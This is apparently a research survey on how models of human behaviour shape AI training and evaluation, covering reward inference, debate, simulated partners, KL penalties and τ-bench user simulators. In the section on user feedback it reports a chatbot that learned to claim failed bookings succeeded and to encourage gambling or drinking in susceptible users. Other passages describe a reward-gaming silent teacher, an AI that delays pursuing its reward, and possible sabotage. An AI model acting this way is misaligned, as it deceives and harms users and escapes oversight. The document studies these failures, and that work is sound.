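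The negative result concerns continuous actions, such as turning a steering wheel. For any dataset and any assumed model, it is possible to construct a hypothetical person whose behaviour is as close to the model as one likes, but whose goals are very different from those the program infers. The squared error in the inferred goals is more than half the largest possible, so it is unlimited if the range of possible goals is unlimited. The construction gives the person a slight extra tendency towards exactly the steering angles in the dataset. This tendency covers such a narrow range of angles that it hardly changes the overall probabilities. But the program scores possible goals only by how well they explain the recorded angles, and the model is badly wrong at those angles.

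Real people are unlikely to be biased in exactly this way, because the construction depends on knowing the data in advance. Hong and colleagues therefore looked for conditions that exclude such cases. Let θ be the numbers that describe the person's true goals, and θ̃ the program's estimate. Under their conditions,

average of ‖θ̃ − θ‖² ≤ (2/c) × D,

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the real person's choice probabilities are from the model's, averaged over the situations the person encounters. Halving D halves the bound on the squared error, so the bound on the error itself falls by only about 30 percent. D is infinite if people sometimes do something that the model rules out.

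The bound requires that only one set of goals fits the data best. It also requires strong log-concavity, meaning that the logarithm of each choice's probability, as a function of the supposed goals, must curve downwards everywhere at a rate of at least c. Roughly, if raising the value of chocolate has made someone less likely to choose vanilla, raising it further must never make that choice more likely. This condition has to hold for the real person as well as the model, and Hong and colleagues give a simple navigation problem in which it fails.

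Even when the condition holds, c can be very small. For example, suppose a Boltzmann-rational person with β = 1 chooses between an option worth θ and one worth 0, where θ is between −5 and 5. The curvature is p(1 − p), where p is the probability of choosing the first option. At θ = 5, p is 0.993 and the curvature is 0.0066, so the bound multiplies D by about 300. The factor is this large because people who almost always choose the better option reveal little about how much better it is.

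Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, criticise these conditions because in most real problems several sets of goals fit the data equally well, and nobody has shown that strong log-concavity is typical. They also object to measuring error by the distance between reward functions. Rewards of (0.01, 0) and (0, 0.01) for two options are close together but lead to opposite choices, while (1, 0) and (100, 0) are far apart but lead to the same choice. Using a measure based on how the rewards rank plans, they find that very mild misspecification can cause very large errors.

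Hong and colleagues report that small modelling errors did not cause large reward errors in their experiments, which included simulated biases and data from real people controlling a simulated lunar lander. These results support their view that the worst cases are rare, at least in small tasks, but don't provide a guarantee for a new task, because nobody can check in advance whether the real person's behaviour is log-concave. A designer can limit the damage by keeping the AI's behaviour close to that of the people it learned from.

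*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) shows that a program tolerates no misspecification if it assumes perfectly optimal behaviour, but tolerates many kinds if it assumes the Boltzmann model.

### Options the person never considered

To use the Boltzmann formula, the program also needs C, the set of options the person was choosing from. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, give the example of a shopper who buys expensive peanuts in flashy packaging because they didn't notice the cheaper, larger pack. A robot that assumes the shopper saw both will infer a taste for flashy packaging and high prices.

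The robot should learn nothing from the purchase, because a shopper who sees only one pack will buy it whatever their preferences. But if the robot assumes that the shopper prefers one pack to the other by 1, without knowing which, and that β = 1, each purchase multiplies its odds in favour of the flashy pack by 2.7. After ten shopping trips, the odds are 22,000 to 1. An AI agent makes the same mistake if it treats a user's silence as approval of a command the user never saw.

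Freedman and colleagues simulated people and robots in small grid worlds where the robot was wrong, in different ways, about which options the person had considered. In most cases the mistake did not make the robot behave worse, and some kinds of mistake were harmless on average. The worst results came when the robot left out some options the person had considered and included others the person had not, among them the best option. The person's choice could then look like the worst available, and the robot learned nearly the opposite of the person's goals. In another test, the simulated person considered only routes that ended at a square marked as the goal, and so walked through lava. The robot assumed the person had also considered a route that avoided the lava without reaching the goal, and drew badly wrong conclusions about what the person valued.

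A person's bias can help a program infer their preferences if the program accounts for it. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) describes a road on which a rational driver would merge in the same way whether or not they liked driving fast. A short-sighted driver who likes speed starts to overtake, while one who doesn't stays in lane, so their behaviour reveals their preference. In simulations with randomly generated tasks, all but one of the types of irrationality tested could make inference more accurate than perfect rationality did, provided the program had the right model of the bias.

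When the program instead treated a systematically biased person as noisily rational, the result could be worse than making no inference. Knowing the type of bias but not its exact strength was still better than assuming noisy rationality. Each simulated person had a single bias that the researchers chose, but real people have several at once. Nobody can directly observe real people's true goals to check the answer.

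### The human judge in AI debate

Some tasks are too hard for people to demonstrate or check, so researchers have proposed letting AI systems argue in front of a human judge. In *AI Safety via Debate* (2018), Irving, Christiano and Amodei proved that a judge who can check only short calculations could settle questions that need far longer ones, if both debaters are perfect. The debaters narrow their disagreement until it concerns one small step. If each round halves the part in dispute, an argument of a million steps takes about 20 rounds.

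The theorem treats the judge as an algorithm that evaluates this last step correctly. Random mistakes are fairly easy to deal with. If five judges each err independently 10 percent of the time, their majority is wrong less than 1 percent of the time. But a majority doesn't help if all five misread the same step. Even if they all misread only one step in a thousand, a million-step argument contains about a thousand such steps, and a dishonest debater needs to hide a falsehood in only one.

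Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023), represent human judgement as an oracle, a black box that the debate can consult. They prove that the debate reaches the same answer as a much longer computation that uses the same oracle. The theorem still holds if people are systematically wrong about something, but both answers will then contain the error.

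Their 2025 paper, *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, addresses a different weakness: a dishonest debater can build an argument with so many steps that its honest opponent can't find the flaw. In its version of debate, a prover divides a claim into smaller claims, and an estimator gives the probability that each is true. The prover then picks a probability to dispute and says whether it is too high or too low. They repeat this until a person can judge the remaining claim. The guarantee requires a stable argument, one whose conclusion doesn't depend on tiny changes in the probabilities. Stability makes small errors in the estimates tolerable, but it doesn't help if people reliably misjudge the final claim.

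*An Alignment Safety Case Sketch Based on Debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, outlines a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. The system is an AI that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it. The case has four claims: training has made the AI good at debate, being good at debate makes it mostly honest, it will stay honest in use, and its work can tolerate some errors. The second claim depends on the judges, because training rewards whatever persuades them.

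Irving acknowledged in *Dodging Systematic Human Errors in Scalable Oversight* (2025) that the safety case assumes accurate human input, although people make systematic errors even with plenty of time, training and tools. Irving proposed a theory in which people can be systematically wrong about a small share of questions, and debates are designed to work despite those errors. This would replace an assumption that is certainly false with one that researchers could test. To test it, they would have to measure that share on questions hard enough to need a debate, where the right answer is often unknown.

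Experiments often use a weaker language model as the judge to avoid the cost of human judges. In *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (2024), Kenton, Siegel and colleagues found that such judges were more accurate after a debate than after hearing from a single AI that argued for a randomly assigned answer. Debate also improved on letting the judge answer alone when the debaters could read a text the judge couldn't see, but on other tasks the results of this comparison were mixed.

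In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan, Hughes and colleagues had models and people judge debates about texts they could not see. Debate raised accuracy by 28 percentage points for both, from 48 to 76 percent for models and from 60 to 88 percent for people, so the model judges were a good guide to how much debate helped people. But *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), an earlier study by Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, found no benefit for human judges reading human-written arguments.

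Researchers can use model judges to reject a debate format that fails even under favourable conditions, and to compare many formats cheaply. They can't use them to learn which false arguments convince people, because models and people may make different mistakes. This would be true even if model and human judges had similar average accuracy, because a debater trained to win will look for the questions that its own judge gets wrong.

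## Training AI against simulated partners and users

Developers can train an AI by having it interact with a model of human behaviour. The human model sends a message or makes a move in a game, for example, and the AI responds. A reward measures how well the exchange went, and training makes high-reward responses more likely. After many thousands of exchanges, the AI is good at dealing with the human model, including any quirks that real people don't share. Its score then overstates how well it will do with people, as happens with any design selected under a wrong model.

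### Cooking with a partner

Programs have beaten human experts at Go and StarCraft after self-play, or training against copies of themselves. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) explains why this works better for opponents than for partners. Suppose a program's strategy would earn it 3 against a perfect opponent. If the opponent makes a mistake, the program might earn 7. With a partner, the program might choose a plan worth 8 to both of them if both do their part, but they might get only 1 if the partner makes a mistake.

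They tested this in a simplified version of the video game Overcooked, in which two cooks share a kitchen. The cooks put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup, put it in a dish and deliver it for 20 points. The researchers recorded about 16 games between pairs of people in each of five kitchens and split the recordings in half. They trained a neural network on each half to predict a player's next move. One network became a training partner for the AI, and the other stood in for real people in tests.

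Self-trained agents scored very well with copies of themselves but much worse with the test network, where they struggled to match an agent that simply imitated people. Agents trained with the first network, the human model, did much better. With 60 real people as partners, the agent trained with the human model scored higher than the self-trained agents in three of the five kitchens, and about as well as the best of them in the other two.

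The advantage over self-trained agents was smaller with people than in simulation. Carroll and colleagues suggest that people learned to work around those agents' habits, which the test network couldn't do. In one kitchen, for example, self-trained agents used only the upper pot and would wait there while their partner filled the lower one. The evidence from people is somewhat fragile. The researchers left out 41 games that were broken or in which people mostly got in the agent's way. With these included, the advantage fell just short of statistical significance.

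The learned human model sometimes repeated the same move forever, so the researchers made it move at random after three steps in one place. In most kitchens, agents that trained with the model from the start left the cooking to it and never learned to play well, so the researchers began training with self-play. They also tried a planning program that calculated nearly the best response to the first network. When paired with the second network, the planner often got stuck in a loop and earned little or nothing, although both networks came from the same group of players. The planner was more vulnerable to this partly because the researchers had removed all randomness from the networks to make planning feasible.

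One remedy is to train with many different partners, but *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) shows that variety in skilled play is not enough. In its example, an agent was trained with partners who knew different ways to make onion soup. When a person preferred to cook with tomatoes, the agent kept adding onions, which made the soups worthless. The paper therefore recommends adding partners whose preferences don't maximise the score. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) describes an agent trained with partners that followed deliberately different conventions, such as which way to walk round the kitchen. When four agents were tested with 25 people in one kitchen, only this agent beat the average score of an expert human partner, and the difference was barely statistically significant (p = 0.045).

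### Driving in simulated traffic

Developers of driving software often compare programs by their scores in simulated traffic, so the model of other drivers influences which programs they keep. *Towards learning-based planning* (2024) describes nuPlan, a widely used benchmark that starts from recordings of real traffic. In its reactive mode, the other cars begin at their recorded positions and speeds, then follow the centre of their lane and adjust their speed with the Intelligent Driver Model. Pedestrians and cyclists don't react, because the developers considered their behaviour too hard to model.

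The IDM is a formula for acceleration. Let v be the car's speed, u the speed of the car ahead and s the gap between them. In its usual form,

acceleration = a × [1 − (v/v₀)⁴ − (s*/s)²],

s* = s₀ + vT + v(v − u)/(2√(ab)).

Here v₀ is the driver's desired speed, a the maximum acceleration, b a comfortable braking rate, s₀ the gap when stationary and T the desired time gap. The second line gives the desired gap, s*, which grows when the car is catching up with the one ahead. Suppose both cars travel at 10 metres per second, with v₀ = 15, a = 1, s₀ = 2 and T = 1.5. The desired gap is then 17 metres. At a gap of 30 metres the follower accelerates at about 0.5 metres per second squared, and at 12 metres it brakes at about 1.2.

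The IDM formula includes only one other car, the one ahead. An IDM driver never changes lanes, swerves, or makes room for someone waiting to merge. A program that stays in its lane and keeps its distance therefore faces few surprises, and PDM-Closed, one of the best-known programs on nuPlan, works this way. According to *CaRL* (2025), it extends an IDM driver by generating several plans with different target speeds and small sideways offsets. It simulates each plan and picks the best by a measure similar to the benchmark's own score. That similarity also helps PDM-Closed, however the traffic behaves.

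*nuPlan-R* (Peng, Yao and colleagues, 2025) replaced the IDM drivers with a neural network trained on recorded traffic, then scored the same programs again. The table shows some of the results on a set of difficult situations.

| Driving program | Score in IDM traffic | Score in learned traffic |
|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed (rules) | 75.19 | 67.33 |
| Diffusion-Planner (learned) | 68.83 | 75.70 |
| PlanTF (learned) | 60.34 | 73.41 |
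| RasterModel (learned) | 52.44 | 51.12 |
| Replay of the recorded human driver | 68.80 | 85.85 |

The driving program PDM-Closed outscored Diffusion-Planner and PlanTF when the simulated traffic followed the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), but scored below both when the traffic followed a learned model. A developer choosing among the three would therefore pick a different program depending on how the simulator modelled human drivers. On a more ordinary set of situations, switching from IDM to learned traffic lowered PDM-Closed's score by only about one point, and it stayed ahead of the learned programs.

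The learned traffic was more realistic by several measures, such as how often cars came close to colliding. But it may favour learned programs, because only the cars most likely to interact with the tested car react to it, and the others repeat their recorded movements. This suits programs trained by imitation to drive as the recorded driver did. It probably also explains part of the recorded driver's higher score, because a replay can't respond when the traffic around it changes. The results are better evidence that IDM traffic distorts rankings than that the new ranking is right.

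*When Planners Meet Reality* (Hagedorn, Donkov and colleagues, 2025) also puts learned drivers into nuPlan, and warns that passive IDM traffic can hide a program's weaknesses. Learned programs can still do well in IDM traffic. *CaRL* reports that a program trained by reinforcement learning beat PDM-Closed in nuPlan's reactive and replay modes.

### Assistants trained with simulated users

Chatbots usually learn from ratings of single replies, which does little to encourage questions that would improve the result later. *CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) used simulated users to reward such questions. For each possible reply, GPT-4o-mini played the user in simulated continuations of a few turns each, and the reply's reward was their average score. The score combined success at the task, a penalty for length, and another language model's rating of the interaction.

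The trained assistant, based on the 8-billion-parameter model Llama 3.1, did 18.5 percent better than the best untrained baseline on simulated tasks in writing, coding and mathematics, and its rating for interactivity rose by 46.3 percent. Wu and colleagues then asked 201 people to write a document with one of three assistants. Satisfaction was 17.6 percent higher with the trained assistant, and people spent 10.4 percent less time than with the untrained model. Training with simulated users therefore helped real users with writing, the only task they tried. Some participants complained that the assistant asked for information they had already given. A simulated user presumably answers the same question twice without complaining, so only the penalty on length discouraged repeated questions during training.

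CollabLLM used one simulator, so it can't show how much the choice of simulator matters. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) trained copies of the same small assistant with the same rewards and changed only the simulated user. One simulator was a language model instructed to act as a user. Another was the same model further trained on real users' messages to chatbots. The researchers scored the assistants with both simulators, then had 283 people compare pairs of assistants on writing tasks.

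| Assistant | Score with role-playing user | Score with user trained on human data | How often people preferred it to the untrained assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 68.5 | 60.9 | – |
| Trained with role-playing user | 88.5 | 72.9 | 50.6% |
| Trained with user trained on human data | 88.7 | 82.5 | 58.1% |

Training with the role-playing user raised the assistant's score by 20 points in simulation, but people had no detectable preference for the trained assistant. The margin of error allows a real preference rate of up to about 55 percent. If the researchers had tested only with the role-playing user, the two trained assistants would have looked equally good. They differed by almost ten points when tested with the second simulator, and also with a third one trained on conversations from another period and with other chatbots.

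Testing with a different simulator is therefore useful, but it didn't fully predict people's preferences. Even with the third simulator, the assistant trained by role-play scored 73.0, compared with 61.1 for the untrained one, although people liked the two assistants equally. The language models that gave these scores had also provided the rewards in training, so the assistant may have learned to write responses that they score highly. The simulated conversations also covered many subjects besides writing.

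Suh and colleagues found no significant benefit from a larger role-playing model. They suspect that a stronger model writes more fluently without becoming more like a person. But when they enlarged the simulator trained on human data from 7 to 32 billion parameters, the assistant trained with it beat the untrained assistant more often on a benchmark of real requests, with its win rate rising from 68 to 75 percent. The choice of simulator mattered most for creative writing and made no significant difference for mathematics and coding, where the correct answer doesn't depend on who asks.

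CollabLLM also used a role-playing model as its simulated user, and training with that model did help people. The two studies used different assistants, simulators and rewards, so it is hard to tell which of these explains their different results. Together they suggest that training with a role-playing user can produce a better assistant, but that a higher score with that user is poor evidence that the assistant has improved.

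*MIMESIS* (October 2026) describes a 9-billion-parameter user simulator trained on human conversations and 13 realistic patterns of user behaviour. Across eight tasks, agents trained with this simulator did better than agents trained with GPT-5.5 when paired with any of nine other user models. A small simulator built for the purpose can therefore be a better training partner than a much more capable general model, though the agents were tested only with simulated users.

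*Not Every User Says It All* (2026) reports training two AI shop assistants, one with a 20-billion-parameter simulated user and the other with a 120-billion-parameter one. After four passes through the training tasks, each assistant did better than the other when tested with the simulator used to train it, by 3.9 and 8.8 percentage points. After eight passes, this pattern had disappeared. The tests consisted of 34 tasks repeated three times, so those leads amount to four and nine successes out of 102. The researchers trained each assistant only once and don't treat the result as a stable advantage for either simulator.

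### Training on feedback from susceptible users

In these studies, separate judges scored the conversations. Companies can also train a chatbot on its users' own ratings, such as a thumbs up, which gives it an incentive to influence the users. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) studied this with simulated users. A language model playing the user rated each reply from 1 to 10. The researchers treated the best-rated sixteenth of conversations as thumbs up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs down, trained the chatbot on both sets, and repeated the process.

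Some simulated users wanted to book a flight or a hotel, but the booking tool always failed. These users disliked hearing about the error, so the chatbot learned to tell them that the booking had succeeded. Others described a problem such as gambling or heavy drinking and gave high ratings if the chatbot encouraged the behaviour. The chatbot had started with ordinary safety training, but it learned to encourage such behaviour within a few rounds.

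Few real users would reward that kind of encouragement, so Williams and colleagues made only 2 percent of the simulated users susceptible. The chatbot received a short description of each user, and the susceptible ones had traits such as trusting it too much. It learned to encourage harmful behaviour in these users while giving the others appropriate advice. This strategy earns the highest average rating, because encouraging the susceptible users raises their ratings, while encouraging everyone would lower the ratings from the other 98 percent.

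The chatbot could learn to identify susceptible users even when the description didn't mention gullibility. In another experiment, susceptible users liked red and the others liked blue, and the chatbot learned to tell them apart even faster. When nothing in the opening messages distinguished the two groups, it had to judge from the conversation and made more mistakes, giving harmful replies in 75 percent of conversations with susceptible users and 20 percent of those with the others.

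Harm that affects so few users is easy to miss. If 2 percent of users are susceptible, a check of 100 randomly chosen conversations has a 13 percent chance of including none of them. The chatbot trained with that share of susceptible users scored the same on standard tests for flattery and toxic language as it had before training. Mixing in ordinary safety training did little to prevent the harmful behaviour. Having another language model remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better in some settings. In the booking task, however, the chatbot stopped lying about the booking and instead tried to talk users out of making one.

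Williams and colleagues simulated all their users, partly for ethical reasons, and wrote the susceptible users' tendencies into the prompts. The experiment therefore can't show how many real people would reward harmful replies, but it does show what training can do if a few would. Simulating only average users is dangerous if a chatbot will later learn from real feedback. Without the susceptible 2 percent, the simulation would offer no reward for harming them, and developers would not learn from it that real users' feedback might.

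### Staying close to a prediction of people

A common safeguard is to start with a model that imitates people and penalise the AI for moving away from it. If π₀(y) is the probability that the imitator takes action y, and π(y) the probability that the trained AI does, developers usually measure the distance with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(π ‖ π₀) = sum over all y of π(y) × log(π(y)/π₀(y)).

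Training then maximises the average reward minus λ × KL(π ‖ π₀), where λ sets the strength of the penalty. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the best policy under this penalty:

π(y) is proportional to π₀(y) × exp(R(y)/λ),

where R(y) is the reward. An action that the imitator never takes keeps a probability of zero, however high its reward. If people never do something terrible and the imitator is perfect, the AI will never do it either.

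But a real imitator only predicts what people will do, and a sensible predictor rarely gives any action zero probability. Suppose the imitator gives a harmful action a probability of 1 in 1,000, although the person would never take it. If that action has a reward of 1, all others have a reward of 0, and λ is 0.1, then training multiplies the harmful action's relative weight by exp(10), or about 22,000. The trained AI then takes the harmful action 96 percent of the time.

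*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) develops this into a general argument, which starts from the fact that KL distances don't add up as ordinary distances do. In the example, the predictor is very close to the person because it is wrong only once in 1,000 times. An AI that copies the predictor exactly is at distance zero from it but infinitely far from the person, because the AI sometimes does what the person never does.

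Their main theorem concerns an ideal predictor that combines every computable explanation of the person's behaviour and gives shorter ones more weight. For any explanation, there is another that makes the same predictions until some new kind of event occurs, and then predicts behaviour that pursues the AI's reward. If this second explanation takes Δ more bits to write down, it starts with at least 2^−Δ times the weight of the first. Past data can't change this ratio, because the two explanations make the same predictions until the event happens. The AI can wait for the event and then pursue its reward almost perfectly, with a total KL divergence of about Δ bits. This divergence is small if the event and the reward are simple to describe.

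More data about people barely helps, because it makes the simplest event that hasn't yet occurred more complicated only extremely slowly. The theorem is worrying if, as Cohen and colleagues assume, the reward is slightly wrong and the most rewarding plans are dangerous.

Cohen and colleagues looked for the same effect in a real language model, Mixtral, which played both a teacher and a student. Training rewarded the teacher when the student's replies sounded positive, and the teacher had a total KL budget of 10 or 20 for each conversation. The teacher learned to say nothing, because an empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward. It used most of its budget to start this pattern, and continuing it took little more. A budget of 10 is enough to make a behaviour almost certain even if the predictor would produce it in only one of 22,000 conversations. Cohen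 and colleagues doubt that real teachers are silent even that often, so the trained teacher probably differed more from real teachers than from the predictor.

A silent teacher is not a catastrophe, and the experiment didn't test the theorem's assumption that the most rewarding plans are usually simple. The ideal predictor is also impossible to compute. But the experiment supports the central point that training can find and amplify behaviour that people would rarely show and to which a predictor assigns a low probability.

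Cohen and colleagues propose a more cautious imitator. It keeps a set of plausible predictors and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them gives it. These probabilities can add up to less than 1, and the imitator asks a person for help with the remaining probability. If the set includes an accurate predictor of the person, an AI within a given KL distance of this imitator is at least as close to the person. This guarantee is also conditional, but with suitable settings the condition holds with high probability, provided that the accurate predictor was among the candidates from the start. In theory the requests for help become rare over time, but Cohen and colleagues knew of no practical way to build such an imitator from a large language model.

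## LLM-simulated users in agent benchmarks

Developers also use simulated users to test AI agents before release. Customer service is a common setting, because an agent that can cancel flights and refund orders may do the wrong thing if it misunderstands the customer. One widely used benchmark, τ-bench, has 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks. In 2026, two research groups replaced its simulated customers with people and compared the results.

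### A τ-bench episode

A language model plays the customer and receives instructions that the agent can't see. In one retail task, the customer wants to exchange a keyboard for one with clicky switches, and to exchange a thermostat for one that works with Google Home. If the shop has no full-size, backlit keyboard with clicky switches, the customer wants to exchange only the thermostat.

The agent is another language model, with tools for searching and changing the shop's database and a written policy it must follow. The two exchange messages until the customer ends the conversation. A program then compares the final database with the single correct result, and searches the agent's messages for any facts the customer was supposed to learn. The agent scores 1 if both checks pass and 0 otherwise.

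The simulated customer affects this score through when it reveals information, whether it corrects the agent's mistakes, and whether it ends the conversation too soon. If the customer never mentions the condition about the keyboard and accepts a different model, the final database is wrong and the agent scores 0, even though it did what the customer asked.

*RealUserSim* (Zhu, Tan et al., 2026) describes an airline task in which the customer is supposed to cancel two reservations. Told to write as tersely as a particular real person, the simulated customer asked the agent to "proceed with cancelling the reservations as listed", and the agent cancelled four. In another task, the customer is supposed to demand a refund five times and then give up without cancelling, but a simulated customer with a hesitant style agreed to cancel at the first offer.

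In the notation used earlier, a τ-bench score estimates the probability that M ∥ E ∥ Ĥ ends in the correct state, where Ĥ is the simulated customer. Any claim about how the agent will treat real customers depends on how closely those customers resemble Ĥ.

### The same agent with different customers

Seshadri and colleagues first kept GPT-4o as the agent and changed only the model that played the customer. The agent succeeded on 67.0 percent of the retail tasks when Claude Sonnet 3.7 was the customer, 67.8 percent with GPT-4o, 71.3 percent with Kimi K2 Thinking and 75.9 percent with Claude Sonnet 4.5. A developer who switched to a newer customer model between two tests could mistake the difference for an improvement in the agent. Some of the difference may be chance, since each figure averages only three runs. The tasks may also have been in the newer models' training data.

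The researchers recruited people from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, and gave each four tasks from a set of 18. To choose the set, they had GPT-4o play both roles five times on every retail task, then picked three tasks at each of the six possible success rates, from 0 to 100 percent. They removed names and personality descriptions from the instructions so that participants would write in their own way.

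To compare people with simulated customers, they adapted a measure called expected calibration error (ECE):

ECE = sum over difficulty levels of (share of conversations at that level) × |success rate with people − success rate in simulation|.

Suppose half the tasks are hard and half are easy. In simulation, the agent succeeds on 20 percent of the hard tasks and 80 percent of the easy ones. With people, it succeeds on 40 percent of the hard tasks and 60 percent of the easy ones. The average success rate is 50 percent in both cases, but the calibration error is 20 percentage points.

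The real results had a similar pattern. The average success rate was 45.2 percent with American participants and 50 percent in simulation. These averages were close because the simulation's underestimates on the hardest tasks partly cancelled its overestimates on moderately difficult ones, but the calibration error was 15.1 points.

Sorting the tasks by only five simulated runs could explain the underestimates, but it explains the result on the middling tasks less convincingly. Sorting errors would tend to move the agent's success rate on those tasks from 60 percent up towards its average of about 68 percent on all retail tasks, but its success rate with people was much lower. However, with only three tasks at each level, one unusual task could have had a large effect.

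### Whose behaviour the simulation matches

The results also depended on who took part. The American participants described themselves as either white speakers of Standard American English or Black speakers of African American Vernacular English. The agent succeeded in 50.6 percent of conversations with the first group and 39.4 percent with the second. The difference remained statistically significant after the researchers accounted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. The calibration error was 11.7 points for the first group and 20.3 for the second.

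Random differences at each level increase the calibration error because they count as errors in either direction. With roughly 70 or 80 conversations per level in each group, chance would add at most about 5 points, too little to explain the gap between the groups. But the study can't separate dialect from other differences between the groups, since all the participants in one were white and all those in the other were Black.

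The gap in success was widest among people aged 55 and over, with success rates of 52.1 and 33.4 percent, but this age group included only 22 speakers of African American Vernacular English. Among participants aged 18 to 34, success rates in India, Kenya and Nigeria were between 43.5 and 46.2 percent, and the differences between countries were not statistically significant.

For a safety claim, the kinds of error an agent makes may matter more than its success rate. The agent took an action the task did not require in 5.6 percent of simulated conversations, but in 7.6 to 13.3 percent of conversations with people, depending on the group. If a company had relied on the simulation to promise that its agent would take such actions in no more than 6 percent of conversations, it would have broken that promise with every group in the study.

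Simulation could also lead developers to fix the wrong problem. Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed conversations with simulated customers and 45 with people, and judged who was responsible. They blamed the agent alone for 48.9 percent of the failures with simulated customers but only 24.5 percent of those with people. They blamed the customer alone for 40 percent in simulation and 62.2 percent with people, who left things out or misunderstood. A developer who saw only the simulated failures might concentrate on how the agent uses its tools and overlook its failure to check what the customer meant.

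### The User-Sim Index

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* covers more tasks and many more simulators. In the study, 451 people in the United States played the customer, with GPT-5.2 as the agent. Three separate groups of participants each covered all 165 tasks, producing 495 conversations. The researchers then ran the same tasks with 31 language models as the customer.

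They combined six scores into a User-Sim Index from 0 to 100. Four of the scores compare behaviour, such as the share of messages that contain a polite word. If this share is m for the simulator and h for people, the score is

100 × 2 × min(m, h) / (m + h).

GPT-4o was polite in 49.0 percent of its messages and people in 15.3 percent of theirs, so its politeness score is 100 × 30.6/64.3, or about 48. The fifth part is 100 × (1 − ECE), with ECE as a fraction. The sixth measures how closely a model's ratings of the agent match people's. The index is the average of all six parts.

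The researchers also compared the groups of participants with each other, to see how high a realistic simulator could be expected to score.

| Part of the index | People compared with people | DeepSeek-V3.1 | GPT-4o | UserLM-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Style, such as length and politeness | 87.4 | 45.1 | 31.5 | 30.8 |
| Amount and timing of information | 97.9 | 86.6 | 84.4 | 50.8 |
| Questions and expressions of doubt | 88.0 | 74.5 | 74.6 | 56.8 |
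| Frustration and changes of approach | 93.5 | 87.6 | 72.4 | 80.0 |
| Success rates, 100 × (1 − ECE) | 91.9 | 88.1 | 90.4 | 86.0 |
| Ratings of the agent | 97.4 | 74.3 | 73.7 | 67.4 |
| Whole index | 92.7 | 76.0 | 71.2 | 62.0 |

DeepSeek-V3.1 had the highest index of the 31 models. More capable models were not reliably better at simulating customers. For example, Claude Opus 4 scored 59.2, while the much smaller GPT-4o-mini scored 72.1.

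One example shows what the style and information scores measure. A customer wants to return an air purifier, and the agent asks for a name, a postcode and, if possible, an order number. The human participant playing the customer typed "Daiki Johnson 80273" and took eight turns to finish. GPT-4o, playing the same customer, answered in full sentences, said it didn't remember the order number, and finished in three turns. Only 1 percent of GPT-4o's messages had three words or fewer, compared with 29 percent of people's.

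Most of the general-purpose models made the agent's job easier. The agent succeeded in 63.6 percent of conversations with people and in up to 77.8 percent with simulated customers. Its failure rate was therefore 36.4 percent with people but as low as 22.2 percent in simulation, an underestimate of almost two-fifths.

The index gives its component scores equal weight, although some matter more than others. GPT-4o writes very unlike a person, but its calibration score is almost as high as the score between groups of people. Calibration may matter more than politeness for a claim about success rates. The behavioural scores also compare averages, so a simulator could match people's average politeness even if all its simulated customers were equally polite. The researchers counted words and phrases automatically, and their frustration score covers every message, not just those that follow an agent's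 mistake.

They also tried to make GPT-5-mini more realistic by prompting it to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express doubt and show frustration after errors. On 50 tasks, the share of polite messages fell from 44 to 28 percent, closer to the 11 percent for people. But expressions of doubt rose from 7 to 13 percent, compared with 6 percent for people. The calibration error also rose, from 0.18 to 0.29, and the index fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

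Seshadri and colleagues had mixed results when they told GPT-4o to be less polite. The calibration error fell for speakers of African American Vernacular English and for Indian and Kenyan participants, but rose for speakers of Standard American English and for Nigerian participants. Eleven of the 18 tasks also moved to a different difficulty level. They take this as evidence that difficulty is sensitive to the prompt, but chance could explain much of the movement. A task with a true success rate of 50 percent has only a one-in-four chance of producing the same number of successes in two sets of five runs.

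### When users and the database disagree

After each conversation, the participants in the larger study said whether the agent had completed their task. They judged the agent successful in 70.6 percent of the conversations that τ-bench had scored as failures. They judged it unsuccessful or only partly successful in 33 percent of those scored as successes.

This doesn't mean that 70.6 percent of the failures were scoring errors. Participants couldn't inspect the database, so they might not have noticed if the agent had changed the wrong order. A customer may be happy with a refund that the policy forbids. But τ-bench accepts only one final database state, even though a problem can have more than one reasonable solution, and earlier audits had found faults in some of its tasks and scoring. A company would want to know both the score and the user's opinion, because they measure different things.

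Simulated users' opinions are also poor substitutes for people's. When GPT-5.1 filled in the same questionnaire, it overestimated how human the agent seemed by 55 percent of the rating scale and the agent's overall performance by 18 percent. It was slightly stricter than people about whether the agent had finished the task. A team that relied on these ratings would think people found the agent much more pleasant to deal with than they did.

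### Comparing the studies

The agent was GPT-4o in one study and GPT-5.2 in the other, and the tasks also differed, so the human success rates of 45.2 and 63.6 percent don't show that one group of participants was easier to serve. Seshadri and colleagues used 18 retail tasks, and in simulation the agent had failed a third of them at least four times out of five. The larger study used every retail and airline task.

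The calibration errors aren't comparable either, because Seshadri and colleagues sorted tasks into six levels by one simulator's results, while the larger study sorted them into five by the average over all its simulators. But both studies found that simulated customers were more polite than people, and that the agent's average success rate was higher with GPT-4o-style simulation or most general-purpose simulators than with Americans.

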